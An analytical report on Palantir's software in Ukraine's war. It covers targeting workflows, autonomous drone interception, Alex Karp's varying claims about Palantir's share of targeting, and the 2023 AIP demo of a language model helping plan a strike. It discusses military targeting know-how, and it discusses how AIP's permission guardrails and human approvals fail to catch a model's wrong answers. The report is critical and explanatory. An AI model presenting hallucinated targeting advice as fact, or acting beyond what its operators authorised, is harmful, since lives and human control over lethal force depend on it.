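# Alex Karp on Palantir's AI in Ukraine and on human control of targeting

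## How Palantir's software came to be used in Ukraine

Palantir Technologies is an American software company, founded in 2003, that sells to armies, intelligence agencies, civilian ministries and businesses. It does not make weapons or sensors. Its customers usually have plenty of data, but it is spread over dozens of systems that cannot exchange it. Palantir's programs join that data so that an analyst or a commander can search it in one place. The CIA's venture-capital arm provided some of the company's early money, and the FBI, the US Department of Defense and the US immigration enforcement agency became customers. Amnesty International has accused Palantir of helping agencies to track and arrest migrants.

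Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has a doctorate in philosophy from a German university and a law degree from Stanford, where he befriended Peter Thiel, one of the company's founders. He describes Palantir's mission as defending the West. Ukraine has used Palantir's software against the Russian invasion since the summer of 2022. Karp has often spoken about that work, presenting it as evidence of what AI can do in a war and as an example of people making the decisions after software suggests options.

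### The visit of June 2022

On 1 June 2022, three months into the full-scale invasion, Karp crossed from Poland into Ukraine on foot with five colleagues, and armed guards drove them to Kyiv. The next day he met President Volodymyr Zelensky in the bunker of the presidential palace. According to a February 2024 Time cover story by Vera Bergengruen, he was the first leader of a major Western company to meet Zelensky since the invasion began. Karp told Zelensky that he was ready to open an office in Kyiv and to use Palantir's data and AI software to help defend Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, also attended, and much of what the public knows about Ukraine's use of the software comes from him.

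Ukraine did not pay for the tools because, according to Bergengruen, Palantir was keen to show what they could do. The company wanted to shed its reputation as a secretive spy contractor, and Karp told her that it could do things on the battlefield that it could not do "in a domestic context". Palantir's earnings data indicated that partner countries had put in tens of millions of dollars to offset the cost.

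Fedorov said the Ukrainians were at first motivated by desperation. His ministry then began to market the country as a place where foreign companies could test military technology in combat, hoping this would also help build a Ukrainian tech industry. Palantir hired local engineers to adapt its programs and deal with the bureaucracy. In late 2023 the team had fewer than a dozen people, who worked mostly from shared offices in Kyiv.

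Officials learned to use MetaConstellation, a Palantir tool that finds the commercial data available for an area and uses them to show it in near real time. The data include ordinary satellite photographs, radar images, which can be taken through cloud, and thermal images, which can show artillery fire. Firms such as Maxar, Airbus and ICEYE sell the images. In *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine*, published in December 2022, the columnist David Ignatius reported that, by Palantir's estimate, about 40 commercial satellites passed over the city of Kherson every 24 hours, and that the company could widen the search to 306 satellites that can resolve detail down to 3.3 metres. Soldiers could use a tablet to request more coverage, and the Starlink satellite network carried the traffic to and from the front.

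### From a sensor to a strike

In military use, *targeting* means finding, identifying, choosing and striking a target, then checking the result. The *kill chain* is the sequence of steps from detecting the target to striking it. Karp uses that phrase for the steps that Palantir's software links together. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) notes that the company markets Gotham, its main product for armies and intelligence services, as an "AI-powered kill chain".

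In this invented example, a Russian howitzer is firing from a line of trees. The steps follow what Ukrainian officers showed Ignatius in Kyiv in 2022 and what a Palantir engineer showed Bergengruen a year later.

1. Reports come in. A satellite picks up the heat of the firing, another makes a radar image through the cloud, a drone films the trees, and a Ukrainian on the ground uploads a photograph. Sensors and people do this work, and Palantir owns none of the sensors.
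2. The software puts everything on one digital map, so that four reports of the same gun appear at the same spot. Much of this is data handling that needs no AI.
3. A model flags the object as probable artillery. Here AI makes a judgement, and the judgement can be wrong.
4. Models compare the ways of hitting the gun, perhaps a missile, a Ukrainian artillery piece or an armed drone, and put the most effective options in front of the officer. This too is AI.
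5. An officer decides whether to strike and with what. This step belongs to a person.
6. A crew carries out the strike, a drone confirms it, and the damage assessment goes back into the system. Palantir says that its models improve with each strike.

Software that works this way is *decision support*, which gathers data and proposes options while a person decides. *Human in the loop* is a stricter term, meaning that the system cannot carry out a given step until a person approves it. A system can require approval for firing but not for identification, so that the officer who approves the strike is choosing from a list that models drew up. That list will leave out a howitzer the model missed, and it may well include a tractor the model mistook for a howitzer, which somebody then has to notice. Neither Ignatius nor Bergengruen reports how often the models make such mistakes, or how long officers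 spend on each decision.

Ignatius was watching a demonstration, which he distinguished from a working operations centre, and he wrote that this was "not an automated battlefield". The version in Kyiv used a limited set of sensors and AI tools, some of them Ukrainian, partly because of secrecy rules. A larger system on the same Palantir platform ran at a NATO command post outside Ukraine. It could process highly classified intelligence, and advisers there passed the locations of Russian forces to Ukrainian commanders. So in 2022 Palantir's software could contribute to a Ukrainian strike through either system. At the NATO post, allied officers did much of the analysis before any Ukrainian saw the result.

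Fedorov told Ignatius that the electronic kill chain had been especially useful in liberating the Kherson, Izium, Kharkiv and Kyiv regions. But Russian troops had left the Kyiv region by early April 2022, two months before Karp made his offer, so Fedorov must have meant more than the tools that followed from the meeting in the bunker. Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, was unimpressed by technology companies' help in general, and told a defence conference in November 2023 that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much."

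### Mines, schools and war crimes

By early 2024, more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using Palantir's products, including the ministries of defence, economy and education. Karp was claiming at the time that the company was responsible for "most of the targeting in Ukraine". Bergengruen saw several of the civilian uses herself, so they are easier to check than the military ones.

The economy ministry was using Palantir's software for demining. Ukraine had become the most heavily mined country in the world, and the software combined the relevant records from dozens of separate data streams. The ministry also worked with the company to model where clearance would do the most good. Yulia Svyrydenko, then economy minister, was using the models to plan how to bring 80% of the contaminated land back into economic use within ten years. Andriy Kostin, then attorney general, said his office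 used the software to link allegations of war crimes to evidence such as satellite images, troop movements and videos that Ukrainians had posted online. An education ministry official showed Bergengruen maps of air-raid alerts, power cuts and road conditions around schools, with estimates of how long pupils would need to reach a shelter with wi-fi. Officials also mentioned using the software to resettle refugees and root out corruption.

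All of these involve the same technical task as the howitzer example, joining scattered records and then ranking what to do next. A mistake in ranking minefields can also get people killed, but officials have weeks to catch it.

### The Brave1 Dataroom

In January 2026 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's programme for new defence technology, opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where companies train and test AI models on data from the war. Lunden (2026), in *Palantir and Ukraine's Brave1 have built a new AI "Dataroom"*, dates the unveiling to 20 January. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* lists Palantir as a partner alongside two ministries, the armed forces and a military intelligence research institute, and describes the platform as built on Palantir's software. The first datasets were photographs and thermal images that service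 members had collected in the field. They showed aerial targets, including the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities.

Here Palantir supplies the software that Ukrainian firms use to build the models. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that, because the data were so sensitive, access was at first limited to Ukrainian companies that passed a security check. By June more than 100 companies had access.

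The purpose also differs from decision support, because the ministry wants interceptor drones that can "independently detect, identify, and destroy aerial targets". It wants them because of the number of drones Russia can build. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's top commander, said in January that Russia could produce more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000. UNITED24 Media's *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine* reports that officials want to identify every aerial target and intercept at least 95% of them. Requiring an officer to approve each interception would slow that down badly. The targets are uncrewed, which removes much of the moral difficulty, but a drone could still hit the wrong aircraft. A model from the Dataroom may still end up in a weapon with no human in the loop at the moment of the strike.

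By June 2026, new Ukrainian interceptors were already destroying Shahed-type drones autonomously, and one Brave1 participant had automated 95% of the interception process, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry did not credit either achievement to the Dataroom or to Palantir. Its list of AI uses at the front also goes well beyond Palantir's known work, and includes drone guidance and forecasts of enemy action in DELTA, Ukraine's own system for sharing a live picture of the battlefield.

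What Palantir gets out of the Dataroom is unclear. Valerii Markus, a serviceman and former chief sergeant, publicly asked whether Ukraine was handing over a key strategic asset "simply for the right to use their program", but acknowledged that he might be missing information, the Ukrainian site dev.ua reported. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*, from November 2026, notes that the government's releases omit who owns the datasets, whether Palantir may keep or use them, and what payments are involved. Palantir said in 2020 that it does not reuse its clients' data for its own purposes, but that statement describes its general policy, not the terms of this agreement.

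### Deep strikes, and Fedorov's departure

Karp returned to Kyiv on 12 May 2026 and met Zelensky and Fedorov, who had become defence minister in January. Fedorov then published a list of what Ukraine and Palantir were doing together. As Levytska (2026), in *Ukraine integrating AI into warfare together with American company Palantir*, reported it, the list had four entries:

- a system for detailed analysis of Russian air attacks
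- AI for processing large volumes of intelligence data
- Palantir technology in the planning of deep strikes
- the Dataroom, where companies were training more than 80 models

Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* gives the same list and specifies that the deep strikes are inside Russia. Both reports are based on Fedorov's statement, so they count as one source.

Better evidence on the deep strikes came at the end of the month, when CNN visited a unit of HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, that plans long-range drone attacks. Khomenko's *Inside Ukraine's Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia* summarises what the journalists saw. The unit uses PRISMA, a Palantir platform that collects data on the routes earlier waves of drones flew, where Russian defences intercepted them, and which areas Russian radar covered. The software uses this data to identify likely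 gaps in the air defences and calculate routes for the next wave. Operators can change flight plans while drones are in the air. A commander with the callsign "Vector" planned the operations. Khomenko calls PRISMA a targeting platform, but the functions in the summary concern getting drones past the defences. The summary does not cover how the unit chooses its targets or whether software is involved in that choice.

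Zelensky dismissed Fedorov as defence minister on 15 July 2026, two months after Karp's visit and six months into the job, and nominated Yevhen Khmara, who has a background in special forces and drones, to replace him (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up*). On 1 September Fedorov announced his own defence technology company. Its first major investor is Karp, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing*. Gonzalez (2026), in *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm*, also names Karp as the backer, although the headline names Palantir, and adds that the venture could alienate Ukraine's European supporters because its expertise is likely to go to American firms. Fedorov drew up his May list as a minister, before the company was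 announced, but he is now a business partner of the man whose software he was praising, so his account of its value needs independent support.

The work seems to have continued after the change of minister. In late August The Insider reported that Palantir staff still travelled to Ukraine regularly and that the company had a small local team in Kyiv, and in November EconoTimes described the Dataroom as running. The politics around the work have become harder. Mukhina (2026) reported that month, in *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash*, that Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, had said that backing Ukraine was now controversial in the United States and that the company's support for Israel was drawing a backlash in Europe.

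## Karp's claims about Palantir's share in Ukraine's targeting

On 1 February 2023 Karp said that Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". He gave no number and did not say whether he meant most of the strikes, the data or the planning. His claims about the company's part in the war have varied a good deal with the audience, some larger than this one and some smaller.

### From the nuclear comparison to The Hague

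Karp had already made a larger claim in an email that Ignatius printed in December 2022. He wrote that having advanced algorithmic warfare systems "equates to having tactical nuclear weapons against an adversary with only conventional ones". Tactical nuclear weapons are smaller warheads designed for battlefield use. Karp uses "algorithmic warfare" to mean fighting from a digital model of the battlefield, with AI analysing the sensor data that feeds it. He added that the public tended to underestimate this power and that the West's adversaries no longer did.

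Karp's comparison covers a whole class of systems, so it doesn't show how much of Ukraine's fighting relied on Palantir's. Later events also did not support it as a claim about military power. *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024) describes a stalled Ukrainian counteroffensive and two armies attacking each other with artillery and tanks about eighteen months after Palantir started work in Kyiv. An essay in TIME from the summer of 2023, which repeats Karp's comparison with approval, offers the excuse that Ukraine still lacked aviation, long-range missiles and ready access to the most classified intelligence. That is fair, but it means the software is only as powerful as the weapons and intelligence connected to it.

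Karp made the "most of the targeting" statement at an event Palantir hosted in Palo Alto, California. Reuters reporter Jeffrey Dastin called the remarks some of Karp's most direct yet on the company's help for Ukraine. A Palantir spokesperson added that the software helps Ukraine target tanks and artillery, for instance. "Helps" is much weaker than "responsible for", and neither Karp nor the spokesperson explained how the company had arrived at "most".

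Two weeks later Karp spoke in The Hague at REAIM, the first international summit on the responsible military use of AI. He said the war had moved the subject on from a "highly erudite ethics discussion". Reuters reporters Sterling and van den Berg quoted him as saying that the ability to find and implement the right technology "will determine what happens on the battlefield". At both events he also discussed who answers for an algorithm's mistakes, but in The Hague his main point was about winning. According to AI Business' *Palantir CEO*, he said of Russia that even a highly accomplished army spending $65 billion a year was at a "massive disadvantage" if it went to war with old technology against an opponent with digital targeting and AI.

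In the same article's retelling of the Palo Alto statement, Palantir was responsible for targeting technologies used "in such weaponry as tanks and artillery", but the spokesperson had named tanks and artillery as Ukraine's targets.

In The Hague, Karp warned that China and Russia had completely understood the lesson of the war, and that the West still needed to realise this. So in his telling, Russia was behind on equipment but already knew what it had to fix.

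### The versions of 2026

A year after Palo Alto, Bergengruen was still quoting the "most of the targeting" line as Karp's view. In Kyiv on 12 May 2026, Karp told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, that Ukrainians had built one of the most important and adaptive targeting systems in the world. "Parts of that system are us", he said, but Ukrainians had built a large part of it. The outlet compared this with his 2023 statement and found him more cautious. In a second write-up of the interview, *Easy-to-Use, Interactive, Adaptive*, Litnarovych reports that Karp also said he had to be "very careful" about describing the company's exact role, and then claimed a "very large role in a lot of the targeting acquisition".

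Karp retreated from "responsible for most of" to "a very large role in a lot of". But the remark about who built the system does not address how much targeting Palantir handles. A Ukrainian team could write nearly all of a targeting program whose targets all pass through a Palantir database. Karp could therefore believe both the 2023 statement and the 2026 one.

Karp went further in an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt on 13 May, saying that when Ukrainians do air defence or targeting, "almost all the code is written by them, controlled by them" (quoted in Events in Ukraine, 2026, *Palantir's laboratory*). Palantir had no access, he said, and he could not tell anyone what the Ukrainians were doing or stop them. He was addressing a worry about sovereignty, namely whether a country that runs its army on American software still controls that army. He was also berating Berlin for refusing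 to buy Palantir's products, and used Ukraine as his example of a satisfied user.

In the same interview he said that Ukraine's forces used Palantir "like an operating system for war", and that it worked even at the level of individual units. The two statements are compatible, since the maker of an operating system need not write the programs that people run on it, or see what they do with them. They are harder to reconcile with the 2023 claim, because a supplier that cannot see what its customer is doing cannot measure its own share of the customer's targeting. Palantir may have had a better view in 2023, and its staff in Kyiv presumably hear a lot from the officers they work with, but without such information "most" would have been a guess.

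Karp made an even larger claim in July, in a conversation with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German media group Axel Springer. According to a summary dated 26 July on the Russian political news site APN, Karp said that Palantir's AI was the reason the Ukrainians and the Europeans had not yet lost to Russia. The summary paraphrases him in a few lines and may well overstate what he said. If the summary is accurate, he was claiming credit for the course of the war rather than for a share of the targeting.

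Around 1 December Karp gave an interview to the Danish business paper Børsen, which outlets in several countries translated. *Гендиректор Palantir Карп* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports him saying that Russia had adapted very effectively to what it learned in Ukraine, much more so than many European allies, and that Europe was only trying to catch up. *Глава Palantir заявил, что Россию недооценивают* (2026), from the state news agency РИА Новости, adds that Europeans often overlook how skilled Russian forces have become with drones. Russian state media obviously enjoyed these remarks, but the two separate write-ups agree on the substance, and it fits Karp's warning in The Hague.

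It fits the nuclear comparison much less well. If Russia could close much of the gap in four years of fighting, the advantage was an ordinary one that an enemy can copy. The TIME essay anticipated this in 2023, noting that once both sides have precision warfare, the battlefield is contested again and the new technology may no longer favour the attacker.

Karp also told Børsen that he travels with about 18 bodyguards because the Russians know what Palantir does in Ukraine. RT translates his description of Palantir's role in the war as "important", while InternetUA's *Глава Palantir пояснив, чому пересувається з 18 охоронцями* (2026) and the Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *力挺烏克蘭遭俄羅斯盯上 Palantir 執行長出門帶 18 名保鑣隨行* (2026), both have "decisive". Karp probably did say something like "decisive", since RT had a motive to tone it down, although the other two outlets may have drawn on one common translation.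 The Taiwanese report adds that American police had recently arrested a Russian national on suspicion of spying on Palantir employees, photographing their laptop screens and tracing where they lived. The arrest supports Karp's account of the threat but doesn't establish Palantir's share of Ukraine's targeting, since an intelligence service might take the same interest in a company that handled a tenth of it.

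### Most strikes, most data or most planning

"Most of the targeting" could mean at least three things:

- that in more than half of Ukraine's strikes, the target went through Palantir's software before a crew fired
- that most of the information about where Russian targets are went through it
- that the higher headquarters, which plan operations and long-range attacks, did most of that planning with it

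The claim about strikes is the hardest to believe, because Ukraine has its own software at the front. Kropyva, a program that Ukrainians created in 2014, calculates the direction and distance of fire once a commander enters a target's coordinates on a tablet. It also assigns the target to the nearest artillery battery or missile launcher, which led the TIME essayist to compare it to Uber. Other Ukrainian tools cover the step before that. When Ignatius asked Fedorov in 2022 which military systems Ukraine had made for itself, Fedorov named DELTA, a live battlefield map that he said held real-time data for military planning, and eVorog, a chat service through which civilians had by then sent in 453,000 reports. Together, these tools can take a target from first sighting to firing solution without Palantir.

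Events in Ukraine suggests that the work divides roughly this way, with DELTA used at the tactical level, where units fight, and Palantir only in higher operational planning. Its author suspects Karp of exaggerating to win over German buyers. This account seems plausible, and if it is right, "most strikes" is almost certainly false, since most of an army's firing happens at the front. But the newsletter is openly hostile to Palantir and to how Kyiv is running the war. It is also inconsistent, since earlier in the same article it credits Palantir with a major role in coordinating drone warfare "at the frontline proper".

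The journalists' visits do not settle whether Karp's claims are true. The program that Ignatius saw in Kyiv showed the trenches at Bakhmut, so the software could do tactical work. But neither he nor Bergengruen describes a front-line unit using it to hit a target. The TIME essayist, who saw the system on a wall screen in Palantir's London office, doesn't either.

Karp's claim is better supported if he meant the target data. Ignatius judged it "a near certainty" that when Ukrainian forces hit Russian command posts or supply depots, they had received the locations from the NATO-side system, which ran on Palantir's platform. His example was the recapture of Kherson, where Ukrainian commanders had both this intelligence and accurate long-range weapons. This is a columnist's inference, but he had spent weeks on the subject and talked to people on both sides of the arrangement. It covers only high-value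 targets in 2022. Drone crews at the front also produce a great deal of target data when they spot trucks and other targets with their own cameras.

The evidence is strongest for planning at higher command. A Ukrainian commander told the TIME essayist how the 2023 offensive was meant to work. Ukraine would first spend weeks destroying command centres, supply lines and munitions depots deep behind the front. Then it would attack in many places at once, forcing Russia to bring its reserves out of hiding, and would track them with satellite and drone images and recognition algorithms. Palantir does not comment on operations, so the essay ties its software to this plan mostly by implication. CNN's 2026 visit to a military intelligence unit provides firmer evidence, because officers there were using a Palantir platform to plan real long-range attacks, but it shows only that Palantir has a part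 in such planning. Neither Karp nor any of these writers gives the number of strikes or plans that used each piece of software, so only Karp's own assertion supports "most".

### Whether it mattered

Bill LaPlante's complaint about the "tech bros" was about what was deciding the war, and he could be right about that even if every Ukrainian target passed through Palantir. He also told the conference that the United States was not fighting in Ukraine with Silicon Valley, "even though they're going to try to take credit for it". After visiting the London office, the TIME essayist gave a figure of two or three minutes from detecting a target to striking it, compared with perhaps six hours under the older process. That speed can help a battery a lot, but it makes little difference when there are no shells to fire. LaPlante's job was buying weapons, which may have inclined him to this view, but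 the stalled counteroffensive supported it.

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Ignatius in 2022 that tenacity, will and the latest technology gave the Ukrainians "a decisive advantage", but he did not single out Palantir.

Karp could reasonably answer most of these objections. Combining scattered data helps most with the steps of targeting that come before the strike. The number of strikes would be a poor measure of Palantir's contribution, because one hit on an ammunition depot can matter more than a hundred on trenches, and the evidence of Palantir's role is strongest for depots. Work that allied officers did on Palantir's platform outside Ukraine would count too. Karp can hardly publish figures about a customer's operations during a war, so their absence doesn't prove him wrong. Together, these points make a reasonable case that Palantir had a large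 part in the targeting that mattered most, which is close to what he told UNITED24 Media in 2026 but less than he said in Palo Alto.

### What Karp stands to gain

Ukraine did not pay for the software, so Palantir has to earn its return from other customers. A "decisive" role in Ukraine is useful to mention when selling to them. An investor in Ukrainian start-ups told Bergengruen that at a recent European defence conference nobody would look at a product without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it. In January 2024 Israel's defence ministry agreed a deal with Palantir for war-related missions. By the time of the Børsen interview, the company had won a contract of about $300 million with Poland. *Demi idiots* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Karp was speaking from Warsaw just after winning that contract when he called Europe's innovation officials half-idiots or cowards. Several European countries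 were then looking for alternatives to his software.

Karp's investment in Fedorov's company also gives him a personal stake. In September 2026, Insider Monkey's *Palantir (PLTR)'s CEO Bets his Own Money on Ukraine's Ousted Tech-Warfare Architect*, citing CNBC and Bloomberg, reported that the company's early priorities would include battlefield robots, jet-powered interceptor drones and cheap AI-guided missiles. In a video Fedorov posted, Karp said the venture could be "defining for the world" and would bring Ukraine's wartime experience to allied countries as a commercial product.

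Karp has business reasons to play down Palantir's share as well as to overstate it. Telling Germans that Ukrainians write and control almost all the code makes the software easier to sell to a government worried about sovereignty. Praising Ukrainian engineers raises the value of the expertise that Fedorov's company plans to export. Karp's modest statements of May 2026 may still be nearer the truth than the one from Palo Alto.

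## The 2023 launch of Palantir's AI Platform

When Karp told his Palo Alto audience in February 2023 that Palantir was responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting, the company had not yet announced a product for large language models, the AI models behind services such as ChatGPT. He announced one on 7 April, in a letter saying that Palantir would "shortly" release its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). He imagined an intelligence analyst in an allied European country asking which special forces units were closest to enemy tanks and had enough Javelin anti-tank missiles to attack them. According to the extracts in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir CEO comments on applying AI to warfare* (2023), Karp called the risks of such AI to individual rights, and perhaps to physical safety, "significant and apparent to most". He still opposed the pause in AI development that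 many technologists were then demanding, and plainly doubted that the West's adversaries would join it.

### How the model reaches the data

The language model in AIP comes from another company or an open-source project, and Palantir connects it to the customer's data. By itself, the model does not contain information such as how many missiles a platoon has. In 2023 it could also process far less text at a time than the records of an army or a large company contain.

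Palantir deals with both problems through what it calls an *ontology*, a structured description of the customer's organisation. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, explained it on a May 2023 investor call, transcribed in StatementDog's *Palantir Technologies Inc (PLTR) 2023 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2023). Part of the ontology describes the things an organisation handles, such as vehicles or insurance claims, and links each to its data. Sankar compared this to compression, because the model can work from a few relevant objects instead of the raw records. The rest describes how the organisation makes and acts on decisions, and supplies the tools the model can use.

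If an officer asks how many Javelins a team has, the model requests the team's stock record, the software checks that the officer and the model may both see it, and the model answers from the number returned. The answer links to the record so that the officer can check it, according to AI News (2023). Actions work in much the same way. The customer decides which tools a model may call, and might let it order satellite images but not launch a drone. AIP logs what the model and the officer do.

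Palantir's older programs could already do much of this. They joined scattered records and restricted access to them, and the system Ignatius saw in Kyiv in 2022 could flag artillery and rank the weapons to use against it. AIP also lets people make requests in ordinary language, and lets one model draw on many of the older programs, including MetaConstellation, and write up the result as a plan. In his launch statement, quoted in McKay's *Palantir Announces Artificial Intelligence Platform for Enterprise and Military Use*, Karp stressed that customers could use language models "directly in our existing platforms". Sankar told investors that the models were quickly becoming commodities and that the lasting value would lie in the applications around them.

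Sankar had made a similar case to a US Senate subcommittee on 19 April. In Sankar (2023), *Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*, he called it a mistake to treat AI as something that works out of the box. He said a military needs to track where its data and models come from, test the models continuously, structure the data to match objects in the physical world, and keep an audit trail of the data, model outputs and human approvals that led to a decision. He also said that technology "must augment rather than replace human intelligence". The advice was sensible, but it also came close to describing what Palantir sells, and he urged the Pentagon to buy such software instead of building it.

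He said language models were already proving valuable in the commercial world for helping to write code, making quick prototypes and searching documents. He listed assistants for operational planning among the "future applications", and said the Pentagon should experiment to learn the models' limitations. Six days later Palantir released a video in which such an assistant helped to plan an attack.

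### The video of 25 April 2023

The video follows a military operator who monitors eastern Europe and types requests into a chat window. AI News lists the prompts. *Battlefield Chat*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what the commander approves. Most of the military detail comes from *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars*, which Matthew Gault wrote for VICE the day after the release.

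| Step | What the software produces | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | A warning that military equipment has massed in a field 30 km from friendly forces | The operator asks for more details |
| Enemy unit | A guess at the likely unit and its make-up | The operator reads it and asks for better pictures |
| Drone | A flight by an MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone, with video of the site | The operator requests the flight and confirms a T-80, a Soviet-designed tank |
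| Courses of action | Three ways to attack: an F-16 jet, long-range artillery, or a ground team with Javelins | The operator asks for the options |
| Chain of command | Delivery of the three options to senior officers | The operator sends them, and the commander approves the ground team |
| Route | A battle plan with a route to the tank | The operator asks for an analysis of the battlefield |
| Missile count | The number of Javelins that "Team Omega" holds | The operator asks for the number |
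| Jamming | An assignment of jammers to the enemy's communications | The commander orders a specialist to jam them |

The operator then asks for a summary of the whole plan.

SAN's *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks* reports that AIP suggested the drone flight, while in the other accounts the operator asked for it. The prompt about jamming refers to "validated" targets, which implies that somebody had already confirmed them, but the accounts don't identify who.

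In this scenario, a person starts nearly every step after the alert, and a commander makes the main decision. But as in the howitzer example, the commander can choose only from the options a model proposed. The three options here did not include waiting an hour for a second drone pass.

The scenario was fictional and doesn't show that anyone used AIP in Ukraine. The enemy equipment is Russian in style, but the opposing forces look American, and Ukraine had neither F-16s nor Reapers in April 2023. Palantir first released AIP to customers that May, so it can't have been part of what Karp claimed credit for in February.

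### Palantir's safeguards and the first objections

Palantir named three "key pillars" of control in the video, as Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* describes:

- AIP runs on classified networks and on devices near the front, drawing on classified and public data together.
- Users decide what each model can see and what it can do, and AIP keeps a secure digital record of operations.
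- Guardrails stop the system from taking actions that nobody has authorised.

These measures mainly guard against a model that opens the wrong file or acts without permission. They do much less about a model that stays within its permissions but gives a wrong answer. The record would help an investigator trace the error afterwards, and the links to the data would help an operator with time to follow them check the answer.

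Engadget and VICE quickly pointed out that Palantir had not explained how it would keep the models from "hallucinating", or inventing facts. VICE called the product an "illusion of safety and control" for the Pentagon. *Battlefield Chat* noted that language models of the time, especially smaller ones, failed at basic maths. The demonstration used Dolly-v2-12b, Flan-T5 XL and a fine-tuned GPT-NeoX-20B, which have between 3 and 20 billion parameters. Those models are long obsolete, so this objection has less force now than in 2023, but a newer model can still misidentify a unit in the field, particularly when the pictures are poor.

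Both VICE and Engadget also objected that the human in the loop hardly did anything. Engadget wrote that the operator "appears to do little more than nod along". That is a little unfair, because at the drone step the operator asked for better pictures before going further. But the pictures confirmed only a tank, while the model had guessed that a whole unit was there. None of these accounts mentions anyone checking that guess again before the commander sends in a ground team, which could then face more than one T-80.

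A promotional film was unlikely to include an officer rejecting the model's advice, so it can't show how officers would behave with the real product. *Demonstrating the Future of War*, a 2025 Opinio Juris essay, argues that companies use such "virtual demonstrations" to claim authority over what future war will look like. In them, the software delivers clean and efficient courses of action within seconds. The essay's criticism fits this video well.

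According to SAN, Palantir said that involving a person at each step should help keep AIP within the rules of engagement. When the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre asked about generative AI in conflicts, a Palantir spokesperson referred it to the company's published ethics. The extract in the Centre's *Palantir response to the use of generative AI in conflict contexts* describes AI as "a tool among other tools". It accepts that suppliers of technology for lethal force have a responsibility to "understand and confront" the ethical concerns, but does not address how often the models are wrong.

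Karp himself raised the problem of hallucination on the investor call of 8 May. He asked how a customer could get what was useful from a language model "without hallucinating your way into a disaster", and also asked, "Who makes the lethal decision?" He said that years of work on such problems had put Palantir far ahead of the market. He then mentioned techniques for controlling access to data and the handoff between software and people, which addressed the question about lethal decisions better than the one about hallucination. Sankar's call for continuous testing came closer to answering the critics, but he made it before the video came out.

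### What Karp told investors

In his 8 May letter to shareholders, Karp described demand for AIP as "without precedent", a line that Palantir (2023) put at the top of its quarterly results. On the call he said he had seen nothing like it in 20 years at the company. He promised customers, businesses as well as armies, "a weapon that will allow you to win". In a passage of the letter quoted in The Stack's *Palantir's CEO* (2023), Karp also argued that how far democracies restrict AI would depend on whether the software industry could build guardrails. Undemocratic governments, he wrote, would not let such moral considerations hold them back.

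The evidence for unprecedented demand was still thin. Palantir was to give the first version to a few selected customers that month. According to Fortune's *Peter Thiel’s Palantir is seeing ‘unprecedented’ demand for its military A.I*, Karp said that Palantir had talked to "hundreds" of potential partners, but it had not settled prices or terms. "We have no pricing strategy", he told an analyst. Palantir planned to take the whole market, especially among American businesses, and work out prices along the way. That same day it forecast revenue of $528 million to $532 million for the next quarter, barely more than the $525 million it had just reported. Investors believed Karp anyway, and the shares rose as much as 21% the next morning.

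The executives described only one early user, an unnamed large insurer. Palantir gave it a pre-release version and within days had built an AI agent to automate claims processing. Sankar later said it took two days, but that the agent depended on two years of earlier work on the insurer's ontology. A customer without that earlier work would presumably wait much longer.

A second demonstration video showed a manufacturer using AIP as a hurricane approached. The software analyses operations at the company's distribution centres and helps staff decide whether to speed up, delay or cancel orders. It also forecasts how the disruption would affect customers' orders and the company's revenue. The design is the same as in the military video, with a warning, a search through linked records and a short list of options. A bad forecast costs the manufacturer money, but it can often correct the error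 the following week.

### AIP's place in the business in 2026

Karp's optimism about demand proved justified. By May 2025 AIP was Palantir's flagship product, and Sankar said that AIG, Citi, BP, Hertz and the defence firm L3Harris were telling their own investors about gains from it (Fortune, 2025). *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports US commercial revenue of $984 million for the third quarter of 2026. That was about nine times the $107 million of early 2023 and, for the first time, more than US government revenue, which was $953 million. Palantir expects about $8.53 billion in revenue for the full year.

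None of these figures isolates AIP's contribution. US government revenue has roughly quadrupled over the same period, so Palantir's existing business was also growing quickly. But revenue from American companies, where Karp said he would push AIP hardest, grew much faster, as one would expect if AIP was driving sales. That pace may not last, because the total value of contracts rose by only 6% over the year while revenue nearly doubled.

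Palantir now sells much of this as "sovereign AI", meaning that customers adapt models to their own data and keep control of them. According to the software-made transcript in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives said that McCarthy Building Companies would save 30,000 hours a year by using an adapted open model to turn project requirements into contract language. They said L3Harris had adapted open models to its own data and in under 48 hours had one that outperformed the leading commercial model it had been using, while its costs fell by 95% in preliminary results. These examples come from Palantir, which is selling the product, but they fit Sankar's 2023 prediction that models would become commodities.

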